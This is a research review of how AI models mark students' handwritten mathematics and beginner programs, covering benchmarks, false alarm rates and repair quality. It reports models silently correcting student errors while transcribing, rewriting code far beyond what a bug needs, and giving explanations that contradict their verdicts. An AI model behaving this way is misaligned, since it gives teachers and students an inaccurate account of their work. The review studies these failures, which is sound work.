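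Nine models attempted error detection, localisation and correction as separate tasks on FERMAT. Every solution in it has been altered, and the only correct ones are 340 with harmless changes, such as a renamed variable, a missing inessential step or an irrelevant remark.

Nath and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate, but it can be estimated from each model's ordinary accuracy and balanced accuracy. About 85% of the solutions are incorrect, so the two measures weight correct and incorrect solutions differently, and together they determine the share of each that a model misjudged. The table shows these estimates, rounded to the nearest 5%, for five of the nine models.

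| Model | Balanced accuracy | False alarms (estimate) | Missed errors (estimate) | Error located | Solution corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.63 | 25% | 50% | 43% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 15% | 55% | 45% | 66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.55 | 80% | 10% | 44% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.52 | 70% | 30% | 18% | 25% |
| Pixtral 124B | 0.52 | 15% | 80% | 24% | 46% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini failed in opposite directions. GPT-4o mini had the highest ordinary accuracy of the nine models, 78%, because it rejected nearly all the student work in a set where nearly all of it was wrong. Nath and colleagues also found that the smaller models often gave a wrong reason when they reported an error.

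Some of these false alarms are debatable. Irrelevant remarks account for 159 of the 340 harmless changes, and a teacher might reasonably comment on an unrelated discussion in the middle of a proof. Some of the missed errors are also debatable, because the only fault in some of the wrong solutions is a fraction where the question asked for a decimal.

The correction scores are higher than one would expect from the detection results. Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged only about half of the wrong solutions when asked whether there was an error. When asked to correct them, it produced an acceptable solution for at least 70%, a lower bound that assumes it handled all the correct work perfectly. This may partly be because, as in MathTutorBench, a model can pass the correction task by solving the problem from scratch. When Nath and colleagues made the model detect and locate an error before correcting it,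 its score fell from 76% to 50%, mostly because it wrongly accepted some solutions and so never tried to correct them.

Four of the models located the error in 39% to 45% of the handwritten solutions. They did only slightly better with printed images of the same solutions (44% to 51%), but better still with typed text (59% to 66%). So these models had trouble with images in general, and even with perfect text they failed on more than a third of the solutions. This agrees with what Lucy and colleagues found when they supplied the teachers' descriptions.

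### Real mistakes and injected ones

A FERMAT solution follows a textbook method except at the alteration, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a model notices one departure from a standard solution. Pupils' wrong work in DrawEduMath can differ from the expected answer in every respect, and a pupil may not even attempt the required drawing. Showing that models read incorrect work less accurately than correct work requires pages from real pupils.

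*Can MLLMs Read Students' Minds?* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ScratchMath, a benchmark of 1,720 wrong answers from Chinese pupils in grades 1 to 9. Each answer comes with a photograph of the pupil's rough work, a reference solution and a teacher-checked explanation of the error. The best of the 16 models tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, explained the error correctly for 72% of the primary school answers and 70% of the middle school ones, compared with 89% and 86% for teachers. Because all of the answers are wrong, the benchmark can't measure how often models report errors in correct work.

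In one case, o4-mini misidentified a pupil's error in solving 4x − 3(20 − x) = 6x − 7(9 − x). The pupil correctly reduced the equation to −6x = −3, then gave x = −1/2 instead of 1/2. According to o4-mini, the pupil had miscalculated −63 + 60 as +3 and written −6x = 3. That line would lead to −1/2, but the pupil never wrote it. A tutor that repeated this diagnosis would be telling the pupil to fix a correct line.

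Models do much better on simpler work. In *Seeing the Big Picture* (2025), the best model marked 288 handwritten arithmetic answers from Ghanaian middle school pupils with 95% accuracy, close to human performance. These problems had objective answers and the pages were fairly easy to read. All the models did considerably worse in a second experiment with pupils' drawings, and much of DrawEduMath also consists of drawings.

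### Corrections made while copying

Many marking systems have a model transcribe the page, then judge the transcription. This sometimes helps. On FERMAT, it raised Llama 3.2 90B's balanced accuracy for error detection from 0.52 to 0.62. But if the model corrects a mistake while copying, the transcription will be correct and the mistake will go undetected.

*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) includes an example from a calculus quiz that asked for the limit of (x² − x − 6) / |x − 3| as x approaches 3 from above. The numerator factors into (x − 3)(x + 2), so the limit is 3 + 2 = 5, but the student wrote 3 + 2 = 6. GPT-4.1 mini transcribed the page three times, and on the third it corrected the sum without saying so. It stopped doing this when the researchers told it not to correct any errors, though they warn that no instruction removes the problem entirely.

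*When VLMs 'Fix' Students* (Seong, Liermann and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on transcribing the FERMAT images and found that they often fixed the students' errors. The paper calls this over-correction, although in marking it leads to missed errors instead of false alarms. The usual transcription score, BLEU, measures overlap with the true text, so one changed digit in a page of algebra hardly affects it. Under a new score that penalised silent fixes, GPT-4o's ranking fell sharply and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most faithful transcriber. Human experts preferred the new score to BLEU, but only by 55% to 39.5%.

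GPT-4o's tendency to correct errors may partly explain why it missed more than half of them on FERMAT. This tendency can't be the only cause, because the model's detection score barely changed when it transcribed the page first.

Models also silently fix errors in typed text. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Mohta and colleagues altered words in typed documents, for example by changing "standard" to "stsnbard". When the largest model they tested misread such a word in a research paper, it wrote the original word 80% of the time. When they replaced every letter at random, it recovered the original word less than 1% of the time. The models seem to fill in the expected word when enough of it is left to suggest one. They may do the same with a single wrong digit in a solution, since the rest of the work gives many clues to the right one.

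A later version of the paper, *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), tested an instruction to copy everything exactly and correct nothing. The instruction removed roughly 30% to 50% of the extra errors that the altered words had caused in two small models. It also made both slightly less accurate on unaltered text, with one model's error rate rising from 0.29% to 0.66%. The instruction is still worth including in a marking system, but a teacher who wants to be sure what a pupil wrote will need to look at the page.

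## Beginners' programs: finding and repairing real bugs

Models are easier to test on programs than on handwritten pages. The model receives exactly what the student typed, and a computer can check a repaired program by running it on a set of inputs and comparing the results with the expected outputs. But these tests can't show whether the model's explanation of the fault is true, or whether the repaired program still follows the student's approach.

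### Two repairs that pass the same tests

Suppose a beginner has to write a Python function that counts the positive numbers in a list, and submits this:

```
def count_positive(numbers):
    count = 0
    for i in range(1, len(numbers)):
        if numbers[i] > 0:
            count = count + 1
    return count
```

Python numbers the items of a list from 0, so a loop that starts at 1 skips the first item. For the list [3, −1, 4], the function returns 1 instead of 2. For [−2, 5] it returns 1, which is correct, because the skipped number is negative.

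The minimal repair changes `range(1, …)` to `range(0, …)`. A model might instead return this:

```
def count_positive(numbers):
    return sum(1 for n in numbers if n > 0)
```

Both versions pass every test. The second is shorter, and an experienced programmer might prefer it, but it replaces the student's loop with a construction that a beginner may never have seen. It replaces the faulty line too, so the student may not learn that lists start at 0. Even if the model returned the minimal repair, it could wrongly identify the `> 0` condition as the bug, and the tests would still pass.

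Edit distance is the usual measure of how far a repair is from the student's code. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) counts these changes in tokens (names, numbers and symbols) and divides by the length of the longer version. The body of the student's function has 31 tokens. The minimal repair changes one of them, a distance of 0.03, while the rewrite takes 25 changes, a distance of 0.81. The excess is the rewrite's distance minus the minimal repair's, here 0.77. An excess near 0 means the repair is about as small as possible.

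### Help requests from 2023

*Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests* (Hellas, Koutcheme and colleagues, 2023) used ten help requests for each of 15 exercises in an open online Dart programming course at Aalto University in Finland. The teacher responsible for the course found 275 faults in the 150 programs, at least one in each. The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 each exercise and the student's code, and asked for suggestions without corrected code.

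The model identified at least one real fault in 82% of cases and all of them in 55%. In 48% it also reported a fault that didn't exist. (The paper's abstract gives 90%, 57% and 40%, which come from an initial sample of 30 requests.) All the programs were faulty, so the 48% doesn't measure how often the model reports faults in correct programs. Reporting nonexistent faults in these programs resembles o1-mini's marking of correct equations as wrong in MathEDU's unfinished solutions.

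In one exercise, students had to print a list in reverse order. One student's loop started one place past the end of the list. GPT-3.5 identified this correctly, but also told the student to remove an extra closing brace that wasn't there. Following this advice would have added a syntax error to a program that needed one small change. The model found every real fault in all ten requests for this exercise, but in four of them it also reported a fault that didn't exist.

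GPT-3.5 did worst on two very simple exercises. For a program that reads two numbers and prints their difference, it found all the faults in one request out of ten and invented a fault in nine. It was generally better at finding faults in a program's logic than in its output, such as a missing word in a printed sentence, which an automatic marker will reject. The model may have looked for faults in the logic even when it was sound.

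The responses also show why passing tests isn't enough. Although the prompt asked for no corrected code, 65% of the responses effectively included a model solution. In at least 20 of the 150, the explanation and the code disagreed. One response advised moving a `return` statement to the end of the function, but its code left the statement where it was. Another 17 suggested features that weren't part of the course. Hellas and colleagues judged fewer than ten responses fit to give to a student unedited.

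### What later models changed

Newer models explain error messages far better than early ones. According to *Debugging Without Error Messages* (2025), an early code model explained them correctly in 48% of cases and gave a correct fix in 33%, while later work with GPT-4 reached up to 99% and 83%. These cases are easier because the message gives some information about the fault. GPT-4 repaired about 66% of the programs in *CodeApex* (Fu, Chai and colleagues, 2023), which also included programs that ran but gave wrong answers or took too long.

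Small models still report errors that don't exist. *Open, Small, Rigmarole* (2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B, which can run on an ordinary laptop, on students' Java exercises. None of its feedback was completely correct, and 86% was only partly correct. The model usually pointed to the right place but misdescribed the error. It also reported missing semicolons directly after `if` or `while`. Putting a semicolon there is a classic beginner's mistake that ends the statement early, so the code after the `if` runs whatever the condition is, and the `while` may loop forever. The teacher in the Finnish study had found this mistake in four of the 150 requests, so the model's feedback could introduce a bug that students already struggle with.

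Students in a real course reported similar problems with model feedback. In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026), students could mark each message as good or poor, and researchers read those marked poor. In 12, the model criticised code that did the same thing as the examples in the course materials. In seven, it found nothing wrong although the program was failing its tests. In three, the feedback was right and the student later used it. These counts can't give an error rate, because they include only messages that students marked poor. They may also miss cases where the model reported a fault that wasn't there and the student believed it. In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025), wrong feedback on code convinced some of the students who read it.

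### Syntax, type and logical errors

The computer reports some errors in programs but not others. A syntax error breaks the grammar of the language, and a type error combines incompatible kinds of data, such as a number and a piece of text. In a language that checks types in advance, the compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, reports both. A logical error produces no message, and the program runs but gives a wrong result.

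Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, collected programs by second-year students at McGill University, 50 with syntax errors, 50 with type errors and 50 with logical errors. The programs are in OCaml, a strictly type-checked language with far less public code than Python or Java for models to learn from. For syntax and type errors, the researchers gave nine models the program and the compiler's message. For logical errors, they gave the models the program and the exercise, but no failing tests. Each model attempted each repair five times.

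The top grade, "Mastery", requires a correct repair without needless changes. The next, "Proficient", covers repairs that work but add unneeded functions or test cases, or reformat the code. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of attempts graded Mastery, and the last shows the percentage of attempts on logical errors graded Proficient.

| Model | Syntax errors | Type errors | Logical errors | Logical errors, with needless changes |
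|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 82.4 | 80.2 | 72.4 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | 81.2 | 75.6 | 67.2 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.4 | 72.0 | 68.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.2 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.0 | 55.6 | 48.8 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.8 | 60.4 | 56.2 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.6 | 42.4 | 43.4 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 43.6 | 37.6 | 33.6 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.4 | 40.8 | 37.6 | 3.0 |

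The best three models were 10 to 14 points worse on logical errors than on syntax errors. For GPT-4o, 20.6% of attempts at logical errors were classed as ungradable, compared with none for the other two kinds. That class includes returning the student's program unchanged, so GPT-4o probably missed the error in some of these attempts. Small differences in the table mean little, because the published grades on logical errors don't add up to 100% for four of the nine models.

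Needless changes look rare, at no more than 8.4% of attempts for any model and kind of error, but that figure is probably too low. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether a model had repaired a logical error or solved the exercise from scratch. A new solution with no unnecessary code could earn the top grade. They also checked only whether the original kind of error was gone and didn't penalise new ones, so a repair that replaced a syntax error with a logical one could count as a success.

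Older repair tools set a high standard for language models. Clara and Refactory repair a faulty program by comparing it with other students' correct ones, and their papers report repairing over 90% of the programs in their own Python benchmarks. However, these tools need correct submissions or tests for every exercise, whereas a language model can attempt a new exercise without them.

### Finding the faulty line

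To give a hint instead of a repair, a tutor has to know where the fault is. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Fault Localization for Programming Assignments via LLM-Guided Annotation*, tested fault localization on 1,932 pairs of submissions from Beihang University in Beijing. Each pair is a student's last rejected program and the accepted one that followed. The set includes 1,500 pairs of short C programs from a data structures course and 432 pairs of compiler projects, which average 1,371 lines.

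In one of the paper's examples, a program tests whether n is prime by trying the divisors i = 2, 3 and so on, as long as i × i < n. The condition should be i × i ≤ n. As written, the program never tries 2 as a divisor of 4 or 3 as a divisor of 9, so it classifies both numbers as prime.

The FLAME system gives a model the exercise, one failing test and, for the shorter programs, a similar accepted submission from the year before. The model copies out the student's program and adds a comment to each line it classifies as faulty. Three models do this twice each, and their marks count as votes. Each vote is split equally among the lines marked, so if a model marks four lines, each gets a quarter of a vote. This limits the effect of a model that marks too many lines.

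FLAME ranked a faulty line first for 62.7% of the short programs and 42.4% of the compiler projects. Two changes to the set-up mattered most:

| Set-up | Short programs | Compiler projects |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 62.7% | 42.4% |
| Best single model, DeepSeek-R1 | 52.7% | 38.9% |
| Without the failing test | 47.7% | 19.2% |
| Models give line numbers instead of comments | 15.8% | 8.3% |

The last row suggests that models can often identify the wrong line but miscount when they give its number. Miscounting may also explain some of the low scores for locating errors in mathematics, since those benchmarks usually ask for a step number. The effect is probably smaller there, because a worked solution has far fewer steps than a program has lines.

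The scores depend on a rough definition of a faulty line, which is any line the student changed before the program was accepted. Lines the student only tidied up therefore count as faulty too. If a bug had two possible fixes and the model pointed to the one the student didn't use, that counts as a miss. In one case, the student had forgotten to update a variable. FLAME explained this correctly, but the benchmark counted a failure because FLAME attached its comment to the line that printed the variable.

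One of the researchers also checked a sample of the explanations and judged 59 of 65 correct for the short programs and 52 of 55 for the projects. The sample included only programs for which FLAME had placed a faulty line among its top five, which it did for 84.6% of the short programs and 66.0% of the projects. At these rates, about 77% of students with a short program and 62% of those with a project would get both a correctly marked line and a correct explanation. In one 1,900-line project, FLAME missed the fault and marked several correct lines as faulty, with misleading explanations.

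Marking the location of bugs helped with repair less than one might expect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 57.2% of the short programs on its own and 60.0% with FLAME's comments. With the comments, it failed to repair a few programs that it had repaired without them. Liu and colleagues think this may be because a false mark led the model to change correct code.

### Locating faults by logic before a model repairs them

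Formal methods can locate faults without a language model. Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations*, describe CFaults, a tool for C programs. One of their examples should print the largest of three numbers f, s and t. It has three conditions, each followed by a line that prints one of the numbers:

| Line | Condition in the program | Correct condition | Prints |
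|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | f < s and f ≥ t | f ≥ s and f ≥ t | f |
| 8 | f > s and s ≤ t | f < s and s ≥ t | s |
| 11 | f > t and s > t | f < t and s < t | t |

Given 6, 2 and 1, the program prints 1. Given 1, 2 and 3, it prints nothing.

CFaults translates the program and its failing tests into one logical formula, in which each statement has a switch for whether it is assumed correct. With every switch on, the formula contradicts the expected outputs. A solver looks for the smallest set of statements to switch off that removes the contradiction for all the tests at once. This is a maximum satisfiability, or MaxSAT, problem, because the solver keeps as many statements switched on as it can. Here the answer is lines 5, 8 and 11.

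The solver needs guidance to give a useful answer. If it treated the line that reads the input as faulty, it could assign the input any values, and could then account for every failure by treating only one condition as faulty too. The tool therefore looks for faults in the program's logic before considering input and output. An older tool, BugAssist, analyses the failing tests one at a time and chooses lines 4 and 13, which read the input and print t. Changing those lines would not repair the program.

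A diagnosis from CFaults depends on the quality of the tests, and it identifies the faulty lines but not the reason they are wrong or what should replace them. In *Counterexample Guided Program Repair Using Zero-Shot Learning and MaxSAT-based Fault Localization*, Orvalho, Janota and Manquinho (2025) remove the lines that the solver identifies as faulty and ask a language model to fill the gaps. They run the completed program on the tests. If it fails one, they give the model that test and ask it to try again.

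The sketches helped all six language models repair more of the 1,431 incorrect student programs, and the repairs were smaller than with the other prompts. Language models with sketches also did better than existing repair tools that don't use a language model. The sketches probably keep repairs small because they show the model which of the student's lines to keep.

Orvalho and colleagues compare sizes using tree edit distance, which counts changes to the program's syntax tree, a diagram of how its statements and expressions are nested. Spacing and layout don't affect the distance.

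### Rewriting more than the bug requires

Current models still rewrite far more code than necessary. Zhu and colleagues inserted one or two small errors into correct solutions to 400 Python problems, so that the minimal repair was known in advance. One of the errors can be fixed by changing one line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and code for handling missing values. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair.

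A model can repair most programs and still change more code than necessary. GPT-5.5, set to reason at length, repaired 82% of the programs, but its average excess was 0.299, more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. Longer reasoning reduced needless edits in some models and increased them in others. The largest rewrites came from errors in slices, which are expressions that select part of a list. A wrong slice boundary is a one-token mistake, like the loop that started at 1 instead of 0, but models often rebuilt the code around it.

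An excess score can penalize a good repair just for being different. Reviewers examined 100 successful repairs with large edits and found needless changes in 82% of the cases they could decide. The other decided cases were valid alternative fixes.

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to keep as much of the original code as possible. This request lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, and it helped in all 50 combinations of model and settings. It also raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 points. A tutor's prompt should include such a request, since it is easy to add. But an excess of 0.131 still means changing about an eighth more of the function than the bug requires.

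Training may be part of the cause. Developers commonly train code models by rewarding them when a program passes its tests, so a rewrite that passes receives the same reward as a one-character repair. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) trained a model with a reward only for correct repairs, and found that its repairs were correct more often but its edits kept growing. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern during training, but less clear results on new problems. After this training, the small model Qwen3.5-4B changed slightly fewer lines per single-line bug (13.8, down from 15.3), but the share of its edited lines that the repair needed fell from 36% to 30%, and it became more likely to alter programs that had no bug.

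Rewarding small edits directly can make models worse at repairing programs. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, one such method brought Qwen3.5-4B's edits down to 2.9 lines, but the model repaired only 38% of the programs, compared with 55% after training on tests alone. Their method instead rewards a model for edits that the repair needs. To find these, it puts each of the model's edits into an otherwise correct program, runs the tests, and looks for the smallest part of the edit that still works. The model still repaired 55% of the programs, with edits averaging 3.0 lines.

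Even the strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, made many unneeded changes. It repaired 86.1% of the programs, but only 61.5% of the lines it edited were necessary. When the researchers asked it to fix programs that were already correct, it left 48% untouched and broke 9.3%.

There is less evidence on students' own code. For a master's thesis at the University of Liège, *Can Large Language Models accelerate the correction of student code?*, Coco (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to correct C homework. After a first round of training, the model repaired slightly more programs but often rewrote them completely. After a second round, which used examples of targeted edits, its changes were more local but it repaired fewer programs. Zhan and colleagues found the same trade-off, though Coco's model was small and all the homework came from one course.

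Inserted bugs need only small repairs, but a student's program may need a large change if it has several faults at once or an approach that cannot work. One student in the Finnish course had to average some long-jump lengths and had written only a line that asks for the lengths, a line that reads one number without storing it, and an empty loop. No small edit could make that program pass its tests. GPT-3.5 replied with a complete solution, which would have scored well on any test of repair, but a teacher would probably have started with how to store the number.

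## Correct programs judged to be wrong

A student may also ask about a program that already works. Two studies from the University of Sydney measure how often models judge such programs to be wrong. Jin and Chen (2025) tested three models on correct programs only in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*. In 2026, they tested five models and added a buggy version of every program, so they could count missed errors as well as false alarms.

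The tasks come from three public collections of short Python functions: HumanEval with 164 tasks, MBPP with 533 and QuixBugs with 40. Many would suit a first programming course, such as counting the digits of a number, but the programs are not student submissions. The correct versions are reference solutions, and the buggy ones are mostly the same solutions with a fault added, so neither looks much like a beginner's work. The models judged each program by reading it, without running any tests.

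### Three ways to ask for a verdict

Each prompt contains the written requirement and the program, and asks whether the program meets the requirement. The prompts differ in what they ask for after that:

- Verdict only: the model answers yes or no.
- Verdict and explanation: the model answers, then briefly gives its reason.
- Verdict, explanation and fix: the model answers, and if the answer is no, it explains what is wrong and writes a corrected program.

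The table gives the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected in the 2026 study.

| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, with explanation | HumanEval, with explanation and fix | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, with explanation | MBPP, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
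| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 |

GPT-4o changed the most. Its false alarm rate rose from 26% to 73% on HumanEval and from 36% to 88% on MBPP. The number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 4 to 0 on HumanEval and from 19 to almost none on MBPP.

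Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected only 4 to 10 percentage points more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest, and Gemini's increase may not be real. In another table in the same paper, presumably from a second run, Gemini rejected 25.0% of the HumanEval programs and 30.1% of the MBPP programs with the longest prompt, less than it rejected with the shortest. Claude rejected 46.0% of the HumanEval programs in that table, compared with 36.0% in the first. Differences of ten points between runs can hide or create increases as small as Claude's and Gemini's, but they can't explain GPT-4o's increase. In the second table, GPT-4o rejected 70.7% of the HumanEval programs and 88.7% of the MBPP programs.

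The open models don't follow the pattern consistently. Mistral Small 3.1 rejected fewer correct programs when it had to explain its verdict, and more when it also had to write a fix. Llama 3.1 8B was strictest with the explanation alone, and rejected about nine in ten correct MBPP programs with either of the longer prompts. On QuixBugs, the share of buggy programs Llama accepted fell from 27.5% to 5% when it had to explain its verdict, then rose to 30% when it also had to write a fix. QuixBugs has only 40 programs, so each one changes the share by 2.5 percentage points.

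### A lower threshold for rejection

A marker who isn't certain has to decide how much doubt is enough to reject a program. Lowering that threshold catches more bugs but also rejects more correct programs, without making the marker any better at telling correct programs from faulty ones. Better judgement would reduce both kinds of mistake.

The longest prompt seems to have lowered GPT-4o's threshold for rejecting programs. On HumanEval, GPT-4o caught 4 more buggy programs with that prompt but rejected 77 more correct ones. On MBPP, it caught about 19 more buggy programs and rejected 267 more correct ones. Its balanced accuracy fell from 86% to 63% on HumanEval and from 80% to about 56% on MBPP.

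The trade-off was poor because GPT-4o caught 96% to 98% of the buggy programs with the shortest prompt, which left few more to catch. It would be worse in a class where most programs work. If 10% of programs were buggy, the HumanEval rates imply that in 400 programs the longest prompt would catch one more buggy program than the shortest and reject about 170 more correct ones.

Mistral's threshold seems to have moved the other way when it had to explain its verdict. On HumanEval, it wrongly rejected 31.1% of correct programs, down from 35.9%, but accepted 14.6% of buggy ones, up from 6.7%.

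Jin and Chen think a request for a fix biases the model towards assuming that there is something to fix. They were surprised that explanations didn't help, since models usually reason better when they write out their steps. But these prompts ask for the verdict first, so the model can't use its explanation to reach it. The longer prompts do change the text the model reads before giving its verdict, which now includes instructions that begin "If your answer was NO".

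The explanations sometimes contradict the verdicts too. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each explanation supported its verdict, and it found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's own answers. In 93% of these, the model had rejected the program and then explained why the program was correct. Gemini's answers had 147 contradictions, and in 88% of them it accepted the program and then described defects.

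### The reasons for rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs by the main reason given.

| Reason | What the model claimed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step | 48.2% |
| Added requirement | The program breaks a rule that isn't in the task | 14.1% |
| Boundary error | The program is off by one or mishandles a limit | 13.2% |
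| Misread requirement | The program breaks a rule that the model has misunderstood | 11.7% |
| All other reasons | For example slow code, poor style or a possible crash | 12.8% |

Complaints about style and speed were rare, so telling a model to ignore them would remove few false alarms. The largest group of false alarms is also the vaguest, because many of its explanations cited a supposed fault in the logic but gave no input on which the program would fail.

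One input is often enough to refute a false claim that a program is wrong. Suppose a model rejects the repaired function from the Python example in "Beginners' programs", which counts the positive numbers in a list and loops over `range(0, len(numbers))`. Its output states that the loop misses the last item because `range` leaves out its upper limit. `range` does leave out its upper limit, but for the list [3, −1, 4] the loop covers all three positions, 0, 1 and 2, and the function correctly returns 2.

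A model can be right to reject a program and still make false claims about it. Jin and Chen print only one explanation in full, for a buggy digit-counting program whose loop runs while `n != 12` when it should run until n is 0. The explanation is right that the loop stops too early for 12345, but wrong that "the same issue occurs" for 11223305. If the loop removes the last digit each time, n becomes 1122330, 112233, 11223, 1122, 112, 11, 1 and then 0. It is never 12, so the program runs forever instead of stopping early. The same is true of the model's last example, 4123459.

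Jin and Chen present this case as one where the model got the symptom right but the type of bug wrong, because it described the fault as missing logic whereas the benchmark labels it a wrong value. But the model had identified the faulty condition, and it was wrong about the symptom for two of its three inputs. Scores for naming the type of bug, which ranged from 38% to 75%, therefore probably understate how often models find the fault. Farrag repeated the experiment with six current models and had other models check whether each explanation identified the change that made the program buggy. The explanations did so in 99.5% of the correct rejections.

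Older models were often wrong about what was in the program. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, read a sample of false rejections by eight models, the best of which was GPT-4 Turbo. In 33% of them, the model criticised a statement that didn't appear in the program or said a feature was missing when it was there. In another 19%, it misunderstood what a statement did.

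### Were the programs correct?

Some of the reasons counted as false were true, because some of the programs labelled correct were faulty. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For 7, the reference solution returns 6, but the factorial of 6 is 720, which isn't a multiple of 7. The example in the task statement is also wrong. It gives 4 for an input of 5, but the factorial of 4 is 24, which isn't a multiple of 5.

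Farrag found several other problems with the benchmark, mostly in MBPP:

- The file of tests defines a checking function but never calls it, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones.
- The 533 pairs cover only 91 different tasks. Each correct program appears about six times, and so does any error in its label.
- More than half of the distinct buggy versions (277 of 528) don't compile, mostly because of faulty indentation, which the prompt tells the model to ignore. Once the indentation is restored, 28 of them are identical to a reference solution with no known fault, so a model that followed the prompt would lose marks for accepting them.

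The table shows how the average false alarm rate changes with the models and the labels.

| Models and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, doubtful programs removed and Java versions added | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, disputed labels corrected | 3.7% | 5.9% |

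The newer models rejected about a third as many programs as the older ones, even with the same faulty labels. We can't attribute the whole drop to better models, because Farrag also changed the system prompt and the randomness setting. The last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected, so faulty programs that every model accepted may still count as correct.

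The last row also leaves out 29 programs that fail only at a numeric limit, for example when a number becomes too large for its type. Most teachers of beginners would mark these programs as correct. Including them gives rates of 5.0% and 8.7%, which are probably better estimates for a first course.

In every row, the models still rejected 1.4 to 1.6 times as many programs with the longer prompt, which also asked for an explanation and a fix. The absolute increase is much smaller for current models, about 2 percentage points with the corrected labels.

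### Newer models

The models Farrag tested rejected correct programs at quite different rates. With the longest prompt, and before the final correction of the labels, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5.2% of the correct programs, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6% and GPT-6 Luna rejected 27.4%. These are small, inexpensive models. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%, and asking it for an explanation and a fix added 1.9 points, compared with 7.8 for Haiku. Some of the higher rates may come from models noticing real defects, so the rates aren't a fair ranking of the models.

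Models that reason at length before answering seem to be better judges. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) asks models to choose the better of two answers to a programming task, and reasoning models consistently beat the others. The small reasoning model Qwen3-8B did better than a 70-billion-parameter model built for judging, while models without such reasoning, including Claude 3.5, scored below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. But the benchmark can't measure how often a model judges a correct program to be wrong, because the model only chooses between two answers, whereas a student usually hands in one.

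*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models on single programs in Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. The set has 114 pairs, each with one correct and one buggy program, and Mahmud checked every label by simulation. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct programs. Together, the twelve models raised 325 false alarms and missed 59 bugs.

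Circuit designs are very different from classroom exercises, but the false alarms had familiar causes. Models misapplied rules of the language, invented requirements about timing or coding conventions, and mistook legal constructions for illegal ones. Reasoning helped some models more than others. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before answering, rejected 15.8% of the correct modules, while GPT-5.4, run without reasoning, rejected 28.9%. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% with or without extended reasoning.

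Strict models also got credit for rejecting some buggy programs for the wrong reason. GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of the correct modules and caught 98% of the buggy ones, but in eight or nine of those catches the defect it named didn't exist. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset signal because of a legal construction elsewhere in it, and neither mentioned the reset. A student given this feedback would learn that the program was wrong but change the wrong part.

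Mahmud's results also suggest that models miss errors more often than Jin and Chen's low rates indicate. On 42 designs, Mahmud compared natural bugs, which models had made while writing code, with artificial bugs made by changing a single symbol. The artificial bugs are closer to how the benchmark bugs arise. Models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones. The false alarm rates were almost the same, at 22% and 21%.

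### The same program written differently

Crupi and colleagues tested whether a model's verdict on a program depends on how the program is written. They took functions from real Java and Python projects, added models' attempts to write the same functions, and ran tests to decide which were correct. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 28% of the correct Java functions and 54% of the correct Python ones. It also accepted 50% of the faulty Java functions and 35% of the faulty Python ones, so in Java it was more likely to accept a faulty function than to reject a correct one.

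GPT-4 Turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which pass their tests, compared with 28% of correct Java functions overall. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a model than code written by models. Another possible reason is that models write correct functions mainly for the easier tasks, which are also easier to judge. Either way, a false alarm rate measured on model-written code may underestimate the rate for student code.

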